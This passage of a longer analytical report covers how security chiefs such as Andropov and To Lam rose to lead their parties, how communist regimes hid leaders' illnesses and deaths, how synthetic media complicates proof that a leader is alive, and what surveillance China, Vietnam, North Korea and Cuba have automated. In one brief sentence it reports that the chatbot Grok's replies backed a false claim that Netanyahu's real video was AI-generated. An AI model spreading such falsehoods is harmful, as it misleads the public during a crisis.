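Unlike Andropov, To Lam had spent his whole career in the police when he became minister in April 2016. Nguyen Phu Trong had created a party steering committee on corruption in 2013 and relied on the ministry to investigate its cases. NYSEAN's *Vietnam's Leadership Upheaval Signals Regime's Security Focus* summarizes the scholar Nhu Truong's argument that Trong's reforms fused party institutions with the security apparatus.

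Between January 2023 and May 2024 the campaign reached the top of the state.

| Official | Post | Resigned | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen Xuan Phuc | State president | January 2023 | Took responsibility for subordinates in pandemic bribery scandals |
| Vo Van Thuong | State president | March 2024 | Police were investigating a developer active in a province he had led |
| Vuong Dinh Hue | Chairman of the National Assembly | April 2024 | Police had arrested his assistant in a bribery case |
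| Truong Thi Mai | Head of day-to-day party work | May 2024 | The party found that she had broken its rules |

The party did not have to put any of them on trial to end their careers. In Hue's case, arresting an aide was enough.

By the middle of May, six of the eighteen Politburo members chosen in 2021 had gone. Under a 2020 party regulation, a general secretary should normally have served at least one full term on the Politburo. Besides Trong, only To Lam and the prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, a former deputy minister of public security, still met that condition. The investigations had therefore removed a few hostile votes and also left most members of the Central Committee with almost nobody to vote for except To Lam.

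It is uncertain whether To Lam planned this. Le Hong Hiep, a researcher in Singapore, calls him the chief executor of Trong's campaign in Fulcrum's *To Lam’s Consolidation of Power*, and notes that it removed many politicians who might have become his rivals. But Trong led the campaign, and the party's Inspection Commission, which To Lam did not control, judged whether senior members had broken party rules. The partisan blog article *What does Nguyen Duy Ngoc’s leading party’s Inspection Commission mean* (2025) describes the commission's chairman at the time, Tran Cam Tu, as an opponent of To Lam. If so, at least one opponent helped to remove To Lam's potential rivals, which suggests that the evidence against them was hard to dismiss. To Lam could still have chosen which cases to pursue first.

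### From minister to general secretary

The Central Committee nominated To Lam for state president on May 18, 2024, two days after Mai resigned. The National Assembly relieved him of the ministry before electing him on May 22, according to the encyclopedia article *To Lam*. A deputy minister, Tran Quoc To, ran the police for two weeks. Luong Tam Quang, a protégé of To Lam from the same province, then became minister.

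Like Andropov, To Lam gave up direct command of the police before becoming party leader. His position was safer because a loyalist replaced him, whereas Andropov's successor at the KGB was a compromise choice.

On July 18 the Politburo announced that To Lam would take over Trong's duties while Trong received medical treatment. Trong died the next day. The Central Committee elected To Lam general secretary on August 3 and, at the same meeting, removed four of its members, including a deputy prime minister and a government minister. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he promised in his first speech as leader that the anti-corruption drive would continue.

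In October 2024, after eleven weeks as both party leader and president, To Lam handed the presidency to Luong Cuong, an army general (Radio Free Asia, *Việt Nam*, 2024). The officials who had accepted a former police minister as party leader evidently did not yet want him to be head of state as well, and the army was the one institution the police could not easily investigate, since it has its own courts and investigators.

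### The congress of 2026 and both top posts

In January 2026 the party's fourteenth congress gave To Lam a full five-year term. On April 7 the National Assembly also made him president again, this time with no sign that he meant to give up the post.

Police votes alone cannot explain this. Le counts three ministry leaders among the 19 members of the new Politburo and seven on the 200-member Central Committee. Fulcrum's other count, which is apparently broader, is 14, still fewer than half the army's total. To Lam's home province, Hung Yen, has more, with 20 of the 200 seats, about three times its share of the population.

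The posts that former police officers hold elsewhere matter more. Nguyen Duy Ngoc, a former police general, took over the Inspection Commission in early 2025, then ran the party in Hanoi, and now heads the Central Commission of Organization, which manages senior appointments. The new prime minister, Le Minh Hung, is a former central bank governor whose father was minister of public security. To Lam has therefore gained control over appointments as well as influence over investigations, a combination Andropov lacked in 1982, so officials who want promotion and those who fear arrest now have to please the same group of people.

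Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam's To Lam consolidates power through personnel changes* (early 2025) identified the small number of southerners in the leadership as a weakness. To Lam has since put an ally, Tran Luu Quang, in charge of Ho Chi Minh City, the largest city in the south.

### Police officers and police powers across the state

The harshest account of this change comes from Việt Tân, an exile opposition party that Vietnam's government classes as a terrorist organization. Its web article *Thể chế công an trị đang "nhất thể hóa" ba nhánh quyền* (2026) argues that police officers are spreading deep into the party and the government. It also says that the police ministry has asked to take over investigating crimes committed within the justice system. This would let the police investigate the prosecutors and judges who are supposed to check them.

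Le's analysis, which is far from hostile to To Lam, supports the claim about personnel. The claim about judicial investigations is harder to confirm, but it fits the ministry's broader expansion. In March 2025 the ministry took over driving licenses, criminal records, drug rehabilitation, airport security and network security from other ministries, and acquired the mobile operator MobiFone. Le adds that businesses linked to the ministry are growing quickly, which he sees as a corruption risk.

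Vietnam's leadership and police are now close, as state media reports show. On June 24, 2026, To Lam attended a meeting of the police's party committee with the prime minister and the chairman of the National Assembly, and praised the force for its absolute loyalty to the party, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *Party General Secretary and State President* (2026). That month he also became head of a new party committee on improving institutions and enforcing the law, according to VietNamNet's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước làm Trưởng Ban Chỉ đạo* (2026).

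The party still formally supervises the police. *Politburo conducts second-round inspection of Public Security Central Party Committee*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, describes an April 2026 inspection led by Politburo member Nguyen Thanh Nghi. On becoming leader, To Lam had courted Nghi's father, the former prime minister Nguyen Tan Dung. The inspectors looked at local police units, economic growth and technology policy, among other subjects, but the announced topics did not include how the ministry chooses whom to investigate. The Politburo also decides when police generals retire, and three former deputy ministers, including Tran Quoc To, left on December 1 (VietNamNet, *Three former Vietnamese deputy ministers of public security to retire*, 2026). These procedures would restrain a minister who acted against the general secretary, but they offer little protection if the two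 agree.

### Security chiefs who failed

Andropov and To Lam are exceptions among security chiefs. Seven men ran the KGB between its creation in 1954 and the attempted coup of August 1991, and only Andropov became party leader. No Vietnamese police minister before To Lam had led the party, though several held high office. Tran Dai Quang, his predecessor as minister, became state president in 2016 and died in office two years later.

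Shelepin is the most instructive failure because he tried Andropov's route to the leadership twenty years earlier. He ran the KGB from 1958 to 1961, moved to the Secretariat, left his friend Semichastny in charge of the KGB, and helped to remove Khrushchev in 1964. Because Shelepin looked like a future leader, Brezhnev dismissed Semichastny in 1967 and moved Shelepin to the trade unions. Shelepin lost his Politburo seat in 1975. Having an ally in charge of the KGB had not protected him from a general secretary who was in good health and controlled appointments. Andropov moved from the KGB to the Secretariat when Brezhnev was dying and could no longer stop him.

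Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB from 1988, helped lead the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev. It failed in three days, partly because elite KGB troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Hua Guofeng, China's minister of public security when Mao chose him as his successor in 1976, became party leader but could not hold on to power.

Ruling parties have learned from such cases to limit the power of police chiefs. After Beria, the Soviet leadership gave no KGB head a vote on the Politburo until it promoted Andropov in 1973. China's security chief, Zhou Yongkang, sat on the Politburo Standing Committee until 2012. Xi Jinping's government later jailed him for life, and no head of the party's commission on police and courts has sat on the Standing Committee since. In 2016, Trong became the first general secretary of Vietnam's party to join the police's party committee.

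This norm only requires a security chief to give up the office, as both Andropov and To Lam did. He keeps his reputation, his ties to former subordinates and his connection to unfinished cases. The norm is also weaker when an ally succeeds the departing minister, as happened with To Lam.

### Would they have risen anyway?

Andropov and To Lam were also senior. Andropov had been a full Politburo member for nine years, knew foreign policy well and had been a party secretary before he ran the KGB. Several of his competitors were dead or sick. Chernenko's election in 1984 shows that seats on the Politburo and in the Secretariat could be enough without a police background. To Lam had been on the Politburo for eight years and was already head of state by the summer of 2024.

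Andropov became leader mostly because his colleagues had their own reasons to prefer him and Chernenko was a weak opponent. The KGB's inquiries also weakened Brezhnev at a useful moment. Its files probably helped Andropov get into the Secretariat but mattered less when he was chosen as leader in November 1982.

Seniority explains less of To Lam's rise. He was one of only two eligible candidates because the others had lost their posts, several of them partly because of evidence from his ministry. Trong's authority was also necessary, since no police minister could have removed two presidents without the general secretary's consent. But an agriculture minister with the same years on the Politburo could not have benefited from Trong's campaign in a comparable way.

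To Lam has not publicly named a successor. Le warns that a succession crisis could follow if To Lam retires or falls ill, because the system now depends so heavily on him. Luong Tam Quang, a Politburo member, is minister of public security, the post from which To Lam began his rise.

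## Hiding a leader's illness or death

A KGB chairman could learn of a Soviet leader's death early, but this helped him only until everyone else knew. In the communist states described here, the leadership kept a death secret for a few hours to about two days, while illnesses stayed hidden for months or years.

### Who gains from the delay

Hiding a leader's illness or death first benefits the few people who know about it. While officials believe that the leader is alive, his appointments stand and orders in his name still take effect. Rivals who don't know lose time they could have spent gathering support.

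Stalin's colleagues used the time between his stroke and his death to agree on who would succeed him. His guards found him paralyzed by a stroke on March 1, 1953, but the public heard nothing until March 4. On the evening of March 5 his colleagues met to divide up his posts, and he died about an hour after they finished.

Hiding a leader's death also gives an heir time to position the army. In December 2011 a South Korean official told the Yonhap news agency that Kim Jong Un had ordered troops to stop field exercises and return to their bases before the state announced his father's death. *Korea* (2011), a weaker source from the military news site StrategyPage, adds that the North Korean army changed its radio frequencies and encryption during the same period. Both steps would have made either a coup or a foreign attack harder to organize, so they don't show which Kim feared.

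Secrecy can also keep commanders from rushing to join a rival, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money in a bank run. Suppose each of ten commanders would abandon the chosen heir only if he expected five others to do so. All ten may have heard that the leader is dead, but as long as none knows what the others have heard, moving first is dangerous. A public announcement removes that uncertainty. The heir's allies therefore want to settle the succession before the announcement, even if many people in the capital have already guessed.

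Finally, concealment lets the government keep making decisions. From February 1951, three of Stalin's deputies took turns chairing the government, but its decrees still carried his signature.

### How long the news stayed secret

| Leader | Died (local time) | Announced | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh | September 2, 1969, morning | September 4 | About two days |
| Leonid Brezhnev | November 10, 1982, 8:30 a.m. | November 11, 11 a.m. | 26½ hours |
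| Yuri Andropov | February 9, 1984, 4:50 p.m. | February 10, afternoon | Just under a day |
| Konstantin Chernenko | March 10, 1985, evening | March 11 | Less than a day |
| Kim Il Sung | July 8, 1994, 2 a.m. | July 9, noon | 34 hours |
| Kim Jong Il | December 17, 2011, 8:30 a.m. | December 19, noon | 51½ hours |

The sources differ on Brezhnev and Ho. *Wednesday November 10, 1982* (1982), a digest of American news stories, lists the announcement of Brezhnev's death under the day he died, but the BBC account reprinted by Macau Daily Times correctly puts it on the following day.

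The party lied about the date of Ho Chi Minh's death. For twenty years it said that he had died on September 3. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flap Over Ho's Will Hurts Hanoi Leaders* reports that the party then admitted he had died on September 2, Vietnam's national day. The leadership probably did not want the anniversaries to coincide. *Radio Hanoi announces the death of Ho Chi Minh* dates the broadcast to September 4, while *Vietnamese president and communist icon Ho Chi Minh dies* (2009) says that officials announced the death "the next day". That phrase may count from the false date or reflect the time difference with the United States. The lie had little to do with the succession, since Le Duan already led the party.

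A long delay in announcing a death is not good evidence of a power struggle. Some of the time went on ordinary work such as autopsies, medical reports and funeral plans. Delays were shortest after the three Soviet deaths, although nobody had formally settled the succession in advance, and longest after Kim Jong Il's, when his son was the only candidate.

### Brezhnev and Andropov

Brezhnev's health declined for about eight years, from the mid-1970s, and by the end television viewers could see it. In September 1982 he began reading the wrong speech to an audience in Baku. The leadership could hide only his diagnosis and how little he was deciding. His colleagues had reason to leave him in place, because each kept his own post and avoided a contest he might lose. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled Andropov telling him that supporting Brezhnev was a matter of stability.

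Andropov's illness was better hidden. His kidneys failed in early 1983, within months of his becoming leader, and he depended on dialysis from then on. He last appeared in public on August 18, 1983, when he met a group of American senators, and he died almost six months later. Time's *Soviet Union* describes how Soviet statements in those months came out as communiqués in his name or through the news agency TASS. One of them, on November 24, ended Soviet participation in talks with the United States on medium-range nuclear missiles.

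Andropov probably took part in such decisions. According to Time's *The Soviets*, written after his death, he stayed mentally alert and could work from his hospital bed. His aide Arkady Volsky later said that Andropov had added a passage to his speech for the December 1983 plenum, proposing that Gorbachev lead the Politburo in his absence. Andropov was too ill to attend, and the text members received did not include the passage. If Volsky was right, the colleagues who handled Andropov's papers overruled him on his own succession without most of the Central Committee knowing. Chernenko became the next leader.

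### Doctors, guards, signatures and schedules

Hiding an illness requires control over the few people who see the leader up close. Soviet leaders had their own medical service, a directorate of the health ministry under the cardiologist Yevgeni Chazov. In his memoirs, Chazov describes regular private meetings with Andropov, then head of the KGB, about Brezhnev's condition. These meetings gave one contender better medical information than the others. Chazov also signed the report on Andropov's death in 1984, which finally disclosed his diabetes and his kidney and heart disease.

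Guards decide who may enter the leader's room, and his private office decides which documents reach him and which leave with his name on them. The party can also stage his public appearances. On February 24, 1985, two weeks before Konstantin Chernenko died, Soviet television showed him voting in a room at his hospital that looked like a polling station. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chernenko* (1985), published a few weeks earlier, listed his absences, including one of more than seven weeks in the summer of 1984.

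In Portugal the staff deceived the leader himself. António de Oliveira Salazar, who had ruled since 1932 through a regime with a single legal party, suffered a brain hemorrhage after a fall in August 1968. On September 27 the president replaced him with Marcelo Caetano. Salazar recovered enough to talk, and until he died in July 1970, those around him let him believe that he still governed. Former ministers came to discuss state business with him, and in 1969 he gave a French newspaper an interview as though he were still prime minister. The public knew about Caetano from the start, so the pretense did not shape the succession. But the case shows that a sick ruler can depend completely on his household to know whether anyone is obeying him.

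### How outsiders find out

A leader's absence from a fixed event is the oldest clue to illness or death. When Andropov missed the rally for the anniversary of the revolution in November 1983, diplomats could not remember a Soviet leader ever doing so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). Time's *Andropov misses a big rally* reported that the party's spokesman blamed a cold and said Andropov's doctors would decide whether he attended the military parade. Rumors that he was on dialysis, which were true, were by then circulating in Moscow and Eastern Europe. But AP (1984) also recalled a London newspaper's story that Brezhnev's son might have shot Andropov.

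Changes in routine can reveal a death before the announcement. On the night Andropov died, Dusko Doder, the Washington Post's correspondent in Moscow, noticed solemn music on the radio and lights burning late in the defense ministry and the KGB. He concluded that Andropov was probably dead. American officials doubted it, and his newspaper moved the story to an inside page.

The funeral committee is a more reliable clue to the successor, though it is named only when the death is announced. Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev each chaired the committee for his predecessor and then became general secretary. Kim Jong Un's name came first on the 232-person list in 2011. The exception is Nikita Khrushchev, who chaired Stalin's funeral committee but ranked below Georgy Malenkov in the new leadership before later overtaking him.

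Motorcades and special trains show where a leader's staff has gone, but not whether he is alive. In April 2020, Kim Jong Un missed the April 15 ceremonies for his grandfather's birthday, four days after his last public appearance. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside North Korea, reported that he had undergone a heart procedure, and CNN reported that the US government was looking into intelligence that he was in grave danger. Satellite photographs then showed a train that was probably his near the coastal city of Wonsan. South Korea's government said throughout that it saw nothing unusual.

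Kim Jong Un had been out of sight for less than three weeks when, on May 1, 2020, Ji Seong-ho, a defector who had just won a seat in South Korea's parliament, said he was 99 percent certain that Kim was dead. Tae Yongho, a former North Korean diplomat, had said that Kim probably could not stand. The next day state media showed Kim walking around a new fertilizer factory, and both men later apologized. In 2014 Kim had disappeared for about forty days, amid talk of a coup, and returned with a walking stick.

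Yet when Kim Jong Il actually died, almost nobody outside North Korea noticed. *Seoul admits intelligence failure* (Lee, 2011) reports that South Korea's president flew to Japan for a summit four hours after the death and celebrated his birthday on the morning of the announcement. American intelligence missed it too, according to a New York Times report on Today. On the day Kim died, North Korean media reported on his visit to a refurbished store. The Council on Foreign Relations thought this coverage had helped to obscure the news.

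Nobody has counted all the rumors, so there is no reliable error rate. In these cases outsiders judged long illnesses, which leave many clues, more accurately than deaths. Rulers often disappear from public view for a few weeks and rarely die during these absences, so even a well-sourced report of a death during one is more likely than not to be false.

### Synthetic pictures of an unseen leader

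No ruling party is publicly known to have used synthetic video to hide a leader's death. The nearest current example is Iran, a clerical state rather than a single-party regime. American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The public has not seen or heard Mojtaba live since.

On December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had still never met Mojtaba Khamenei (Israel National News, *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026). He insisted that Khamenei was in full control and staying out of sight for security reasons. Some senior officials say they have met him, but the authorities have released no footage of a recent meeting. In April three people close to Khamenei's circle told Hafezi and McDowall of Reuters that the strike had disfigured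 his face and that he joined meetings by audio link.

Khamenei's absence has been useful to the officials who negotiate with Washington. Salem, in *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*, quotes the analyst Ali Vaez, who thinks these officials protect themselves from criticism by attributing views to Khamenei, since he cannot contradict them. But the protection is incomplete. When Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz open, an outlet linked to the state objected that such a step required the leadership's approval. A leader's absence can also make subordinates doubt that an order came from him.

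Images have added to the confusion:

- In March a BBC journalist found a Google watermark showing that AI tools had altered Khamenei's published portrait, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's profile photo flagged as AI-generated amid injury reports*.
- In July CBC's *Fact check* (2026) found that Google's AI had edited or generated another photograph in Iranian media.
- In August an Iranian agency released a video without a date or place, as Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) noted. The next day the Russian channel Zvezda cited an Iranian source who said that it predated his appointment.

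Salem also writes that the regime has used AI-generated videos of Khamenei delivering messages. Other such videos did not come from the regime. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found no sign that any official account had published a popular clip of Khamenei entering an operations room. A faked video is also poor evidence that its subject is dead, because a living man with a badly injured face would have an obvious reason to use one.

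Genuine video may also fail to convince people. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018, and over the next two months the public saw only a photograph and two silent videos, according to Africanews' *I am now fine, Ali Bongo tells Gabonese in New Year message* (2019). The months of official silence had already made people suspicious, and when he spoke in a New Year's address, many thought he looked wrong and suspected a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and cited the video as one of their reasons. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* reports that forensic analysis found no manipulation.

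### Whether authentication would help

In March 2026, false rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, describes how people dismissed his real press conference as AI-generated because one frame seemed to show six fingers. BOOM reported that the chatbot Grok's replies to users supported this claim. Netanyahu then filmed himself in a café. One forensic company found no signs of AI in that video, but two university researchers who tested his clips got mixed results. The café's own photographs of the visit were better evidence because they did not come from the government, and a closed state has few such independent sources.

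Signed media are a partial remedy. A camera or broadcaster attaches a cryptographic signature to a recording, so that viewers can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. This would expose forgeries by outsiders. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* examined one such speech by the country's ruler. It ran for more than 25 minutes, and one copy drew 626,000 likes. But a signature proves only that somebody with the right key signed the file. A state broadcaster could sign a fabricated video of its own leader. Aides who held a dead leader's key could use it much as Stalin's deputies used his name, including to command an automated system that checked only the signature.

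Governments used to show that a leader was alive by linking the leader to a particular date. In October 2006, during his illness, Fidel Castro appeared on television with that day's newspaper. AI tools can now fake such footage with any front page. A live conversation with a foreign visitor who knows the leader is much harder to fake, especially if the visitor chooses the questions. A leader hiding from assassins may have good reason to refuse such a meeting, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of illness or death.

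If a ruler held such meetings regularly, a sudden stop would be more informative, as Andropov's absence from the 1983 rally was. Rulers who want to keep the option of concealment therefore have a reason not to hold them regularly.

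## What surveillance and force are automated today, and who commands them

Aides who held a dead leader's signing key could command machines only if the state owned machines that obeyed orders signed with it. Nobody has shown that China, Vietnam, North Korea or Cuba has an armed force of that kind for use at home. Their police have software that watches people and advises or directs officers. The armies of China and North Korea are also adding drones and vehicles that need fewer people to operate. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a study by the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation, reports that people still make most public security decisions, while algorithms increasingly offer options and sometimes carry them out.

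### Cameras and police platforms in China

China's police began linking their records into a national network, the Golden Shield, around 2000. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that by 2017 the retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, was briefing the Politburo Standing Committee on using AI to predict threats to social order. Officials bought surveillance cameras in thousands of separate purchases. *State of Surveillance* (ChinaFile, 2020) analyzed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found officials buying equipment in both the largest cities and the smallest villages. Coordination among these systems was "partial at best".

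Most of these networks advise officers. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper described how software in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Australian think tank, collects this and many similar examples. One is a "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, which pools video and sensor data for the local government and the police. A procurement document for one part of Pudong required software that raises an alarm when a crowd gathers and can pass the alarm to the City Brain. It also promised automatic enforcement against illegal parking and street vendors. It is unclear how this works in practice, but parking fines may be the closest Chinese policing comes to penalties issued without an officer.

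Local authorities in China are adding models that interpret images and language to millions of old cameras, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The older network could recognize a particular face or license plate, while the new software is supposed to analyze behavior and predict unrest.

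Police are probably better at following people they have already identified. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a platform for the police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics. A security researcher known as NetAskari found a test version on the open internet, filled with real data. It recorded the train carriage and seat in which people arrived, photographs from the gates of ski resorts, and how much gasoline they used, and it drew graphs of who met whom on camera. Some foreign journalists were tagged "trackable", which could alert the police when they entered the area. The test version is better evidence than a sales brochure, but it doesn't show how officers used the finished platform.

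Officials also use software to help decide how to handle suspects. In 2017 the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission assigned Shanghai to build the 206 System, which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It helps officials judge whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that its recommendations drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history.

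### The data platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the northwestern region where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims en masse since 2017, software has directed officers. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and produced lists of people for officials to investigate. According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

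Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk or confused them with others, but, as Ryan and colleagues note, police had orders to follow it without question. A ruler can therefore take away much of an officer's discretion by ordering them to follow software, long before machines can make arrests. The regional party leadership oversaw the campaign, and a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group built the platform. The leaked documents mostly describe 2017 and 2018, and it is unclear how much the police rely on the platform today.

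### Language models, drones and vehicles

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025. By February, Hangzhou had connected the model to its City Brain, and many local police bureaus soon announced that they were using it for risk assessment, dispatch or data analysis. A county bureau in Gansu province said its platform could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. These uses are advisory, and government guidelines from October 2025 (translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University) also describe large models as tools for assisting officials.

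The army is buying similar tools. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that a number of defense companies have won army contracts to develop AI tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering command, surveillance and targeting, among other functions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that many Chinese military decision-makers are starting to recognize that integrating AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

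An agency that downloads a model like R1 and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Relying on a foreign service is riskier. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how the American company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government that was misusing its Claude models.

Chinese police commonly use drones, mostly for surveillance. In 2024 one police unit in the city of Jiujiang reported more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometers. Ground robots are newer. A photograph published with Rinaldi and Mei (2026), *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, shows patrol robots with all-round cameras in a Beijing park in June 2026. Military automation has gone further. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer,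 had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology and can carry out combat-support missions by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. These examples don't establish that Chinese police have a machine authorized to shoot someone without a human decision.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The main quantitative evidence that such purchases strengthen a regime comes from an earlier paper, *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, which the GDELT project had extracted from news reports, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 28,023 of the contracts as public security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

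The study first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative unit usually centered on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies.

Whether the purchases then reduced unrest was harder to determine, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police can't influence. Conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether unrest breaks out in one place on a day when it is happening elsewhere in China. If AI reduces unrest, the same weather should lead to less unrest where the police have already bought more of the technology.

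| What a prefecture had more of (by one standard deviation) | Change in the effect of weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial-recognition contracts | About a quarter smaller |
| Those contracts combined with high-resolution cameras | At least half smaller |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| AI contracts of banks, hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | No clear change |

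The last row makes it less likely that the police result just reflects richer or better-run local governments. But only the weather was random, and prefectures chose how much AI to buy. The one-quarter estimate is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts but did not measure how officers used the products, and they did not conclude that AI is the main source of China's stability.

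The study's larger limitation for understanding a succession is that its main analysis left out contracts with the central and provincial governments and measured public unrest, not conflict among leaders. Its findings on staffing are more relevant. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. If this left fewer officers on patrol, fewer could refuse an order at the scene.

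Later work has been more skeptical about prediction. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) argues that any system that labels people as risky must either flag many innocent people or miss real opponents, and that better engineering cannot remove this tradeoff. For example, suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning protests, and that software catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organizers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1 percent of those flagged would be organizers.

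Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them, and that citizens adapt by wearing masks or using coded language. In November 2022, protests against pandemic controls spread across the country despite the cameras, and Beijing abandoned most of the controls within weeks. These protests are compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*, since a smaller response to bad weather does not rule out a national protest.

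The false alarms would matter much less in a succession crisis, because the contenders and their main allies number a few hundred at most and everyone in the leadership knows their names. A security chief would only need to locate them, which is closer to what the Zhangjiakou platform did for journalists. Outsiders do not know whether such platforms hold data on senior leaders, whose cars, guards and telephones belong to separate systems.

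### Vietnam's police ministry

Vietnam has put far more under one institution, the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry runs the national population database, issues chip-based identity cards, and operates VNeID, the app citizens use to prove their identity online. A law in force since July 2024 allows it to add iris scans to people's records, and in some cases voice and DNA data. It also runs the national data center that opened outside Hanoi in August 2025. These systems automate identity checks, not decisions about whom to arrest, but they give the ministry the records that such decisions would require.

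The ministry is also building surveillance systems. Hanoi's police planned to begin operating 2,460 new AI cameras on July 1, 2026, as part of a project for a city command center, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi police to deploy 2,460 AI cameras to boost security* (2026). By September they were in a second phase of testing surveillance drones with AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi police bring AI, smart tech to public safety* (2026). The ministry also leads a plan for a traffic data center. The government plans to put cameras on every expressway, according to *Việt Nam sẽ lắp camera giám sát trên 100% tuyến đường bộ* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.

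To Lam wants the ministry to make its own technology. In August 2026 he visited its Academy of Security Engineering and Technology and asked it to train students to design and develop technologies as well as use them, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Top leader requests Academy of Security Engineering and Technology to lead* (2026). The ministry still seeks outside help. In July the minister, Luong Tam Quang, proposed closer cooperation on AI vision, big data and data centers, as Viet Nam News' *High-tech cooperation advanced to strengthen public security* (2026) reports.

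### North Korea and Cuba

North Korea's best-documented automation is in its phones and tablets. German security researchers who examined a North Korean tablet in 2016 found that it opened only files approved by the state or created on the same device. It also took screenshots that the user could view but not delete. In 2025 the BBC examined a smuggled smartphone that took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the user could not open. Such devices block foreign films automatically, but an inspector still has to collect the phone and look at the screenshots.

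Cameras are spreading in North Korean workplaces, schools and public places, but informers remain essential to surveillance. Martyn Williams and Natalia Slavney, who studied the country's digital surveillance for the Stimson Center in 2024, identified poor electricity supplies and weak networks as obstacles to a national system.

North Korea's drones are harder to assess. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. Photographs showed drones hitting targets, but could not show whether software had chosen the targets or an operator had guided the drones from the ground.

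Cuba's automation is mainly in its telecommunications network. The state company ETECSA controls nearly all internet and mobile service. In 2016 Cuban journalists discovered that it was silently blocking text messages that contained words such as "democracy" and "hunger strike". During the protests of July 11, 2021, monitoring groups recorded interruptions to mobile internet and restrictions on several messaging apps. Filters like these block messages without an officer, but they cannot physically stop people, so the interior ministry still needed police on the streets that day.

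### Announced systems and working ones

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese systems comes from people trying to sell or buy them. Wang reported on a police technology conference in Beijing for the New York Times in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), and found it hard to tell which products worked and which were hype. A ministry researcher there suggested that robots could replace some patrols and learn to look for protest banners. At a police equipment exhibition in June 2026, companies advertised cameras as able to measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation", as Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*.

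Documents differ in what they can prove:

- A patent is evidence of an idea. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes one for software that would warn police as an incident began to develop, and learn from the incidents it missed.
- A request for proposals shows what an office wants, and a contract shows what it has paid for. The city of Dongguan, for example, awarded a $2 million contract to profile mobile phone users by their movements, deliveries and contacts.
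- Leaked company files show what a contractor was doing or hoped to do. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, studied files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.
- Real data in a police platform, as in Zhangjiakou, is better evidence that the system could operate. Figures on errors and arrests would be better still, but police forces almost never publish them.

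A surveillance system can influence the public even if it doesn't work well. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher whom Wang interviewed, points out that people behave cautiously as long as they think someone is watching. The effect may be weaker on a general or a Politburo member, who can ask the people running the system what it can do.

### Who runs each system

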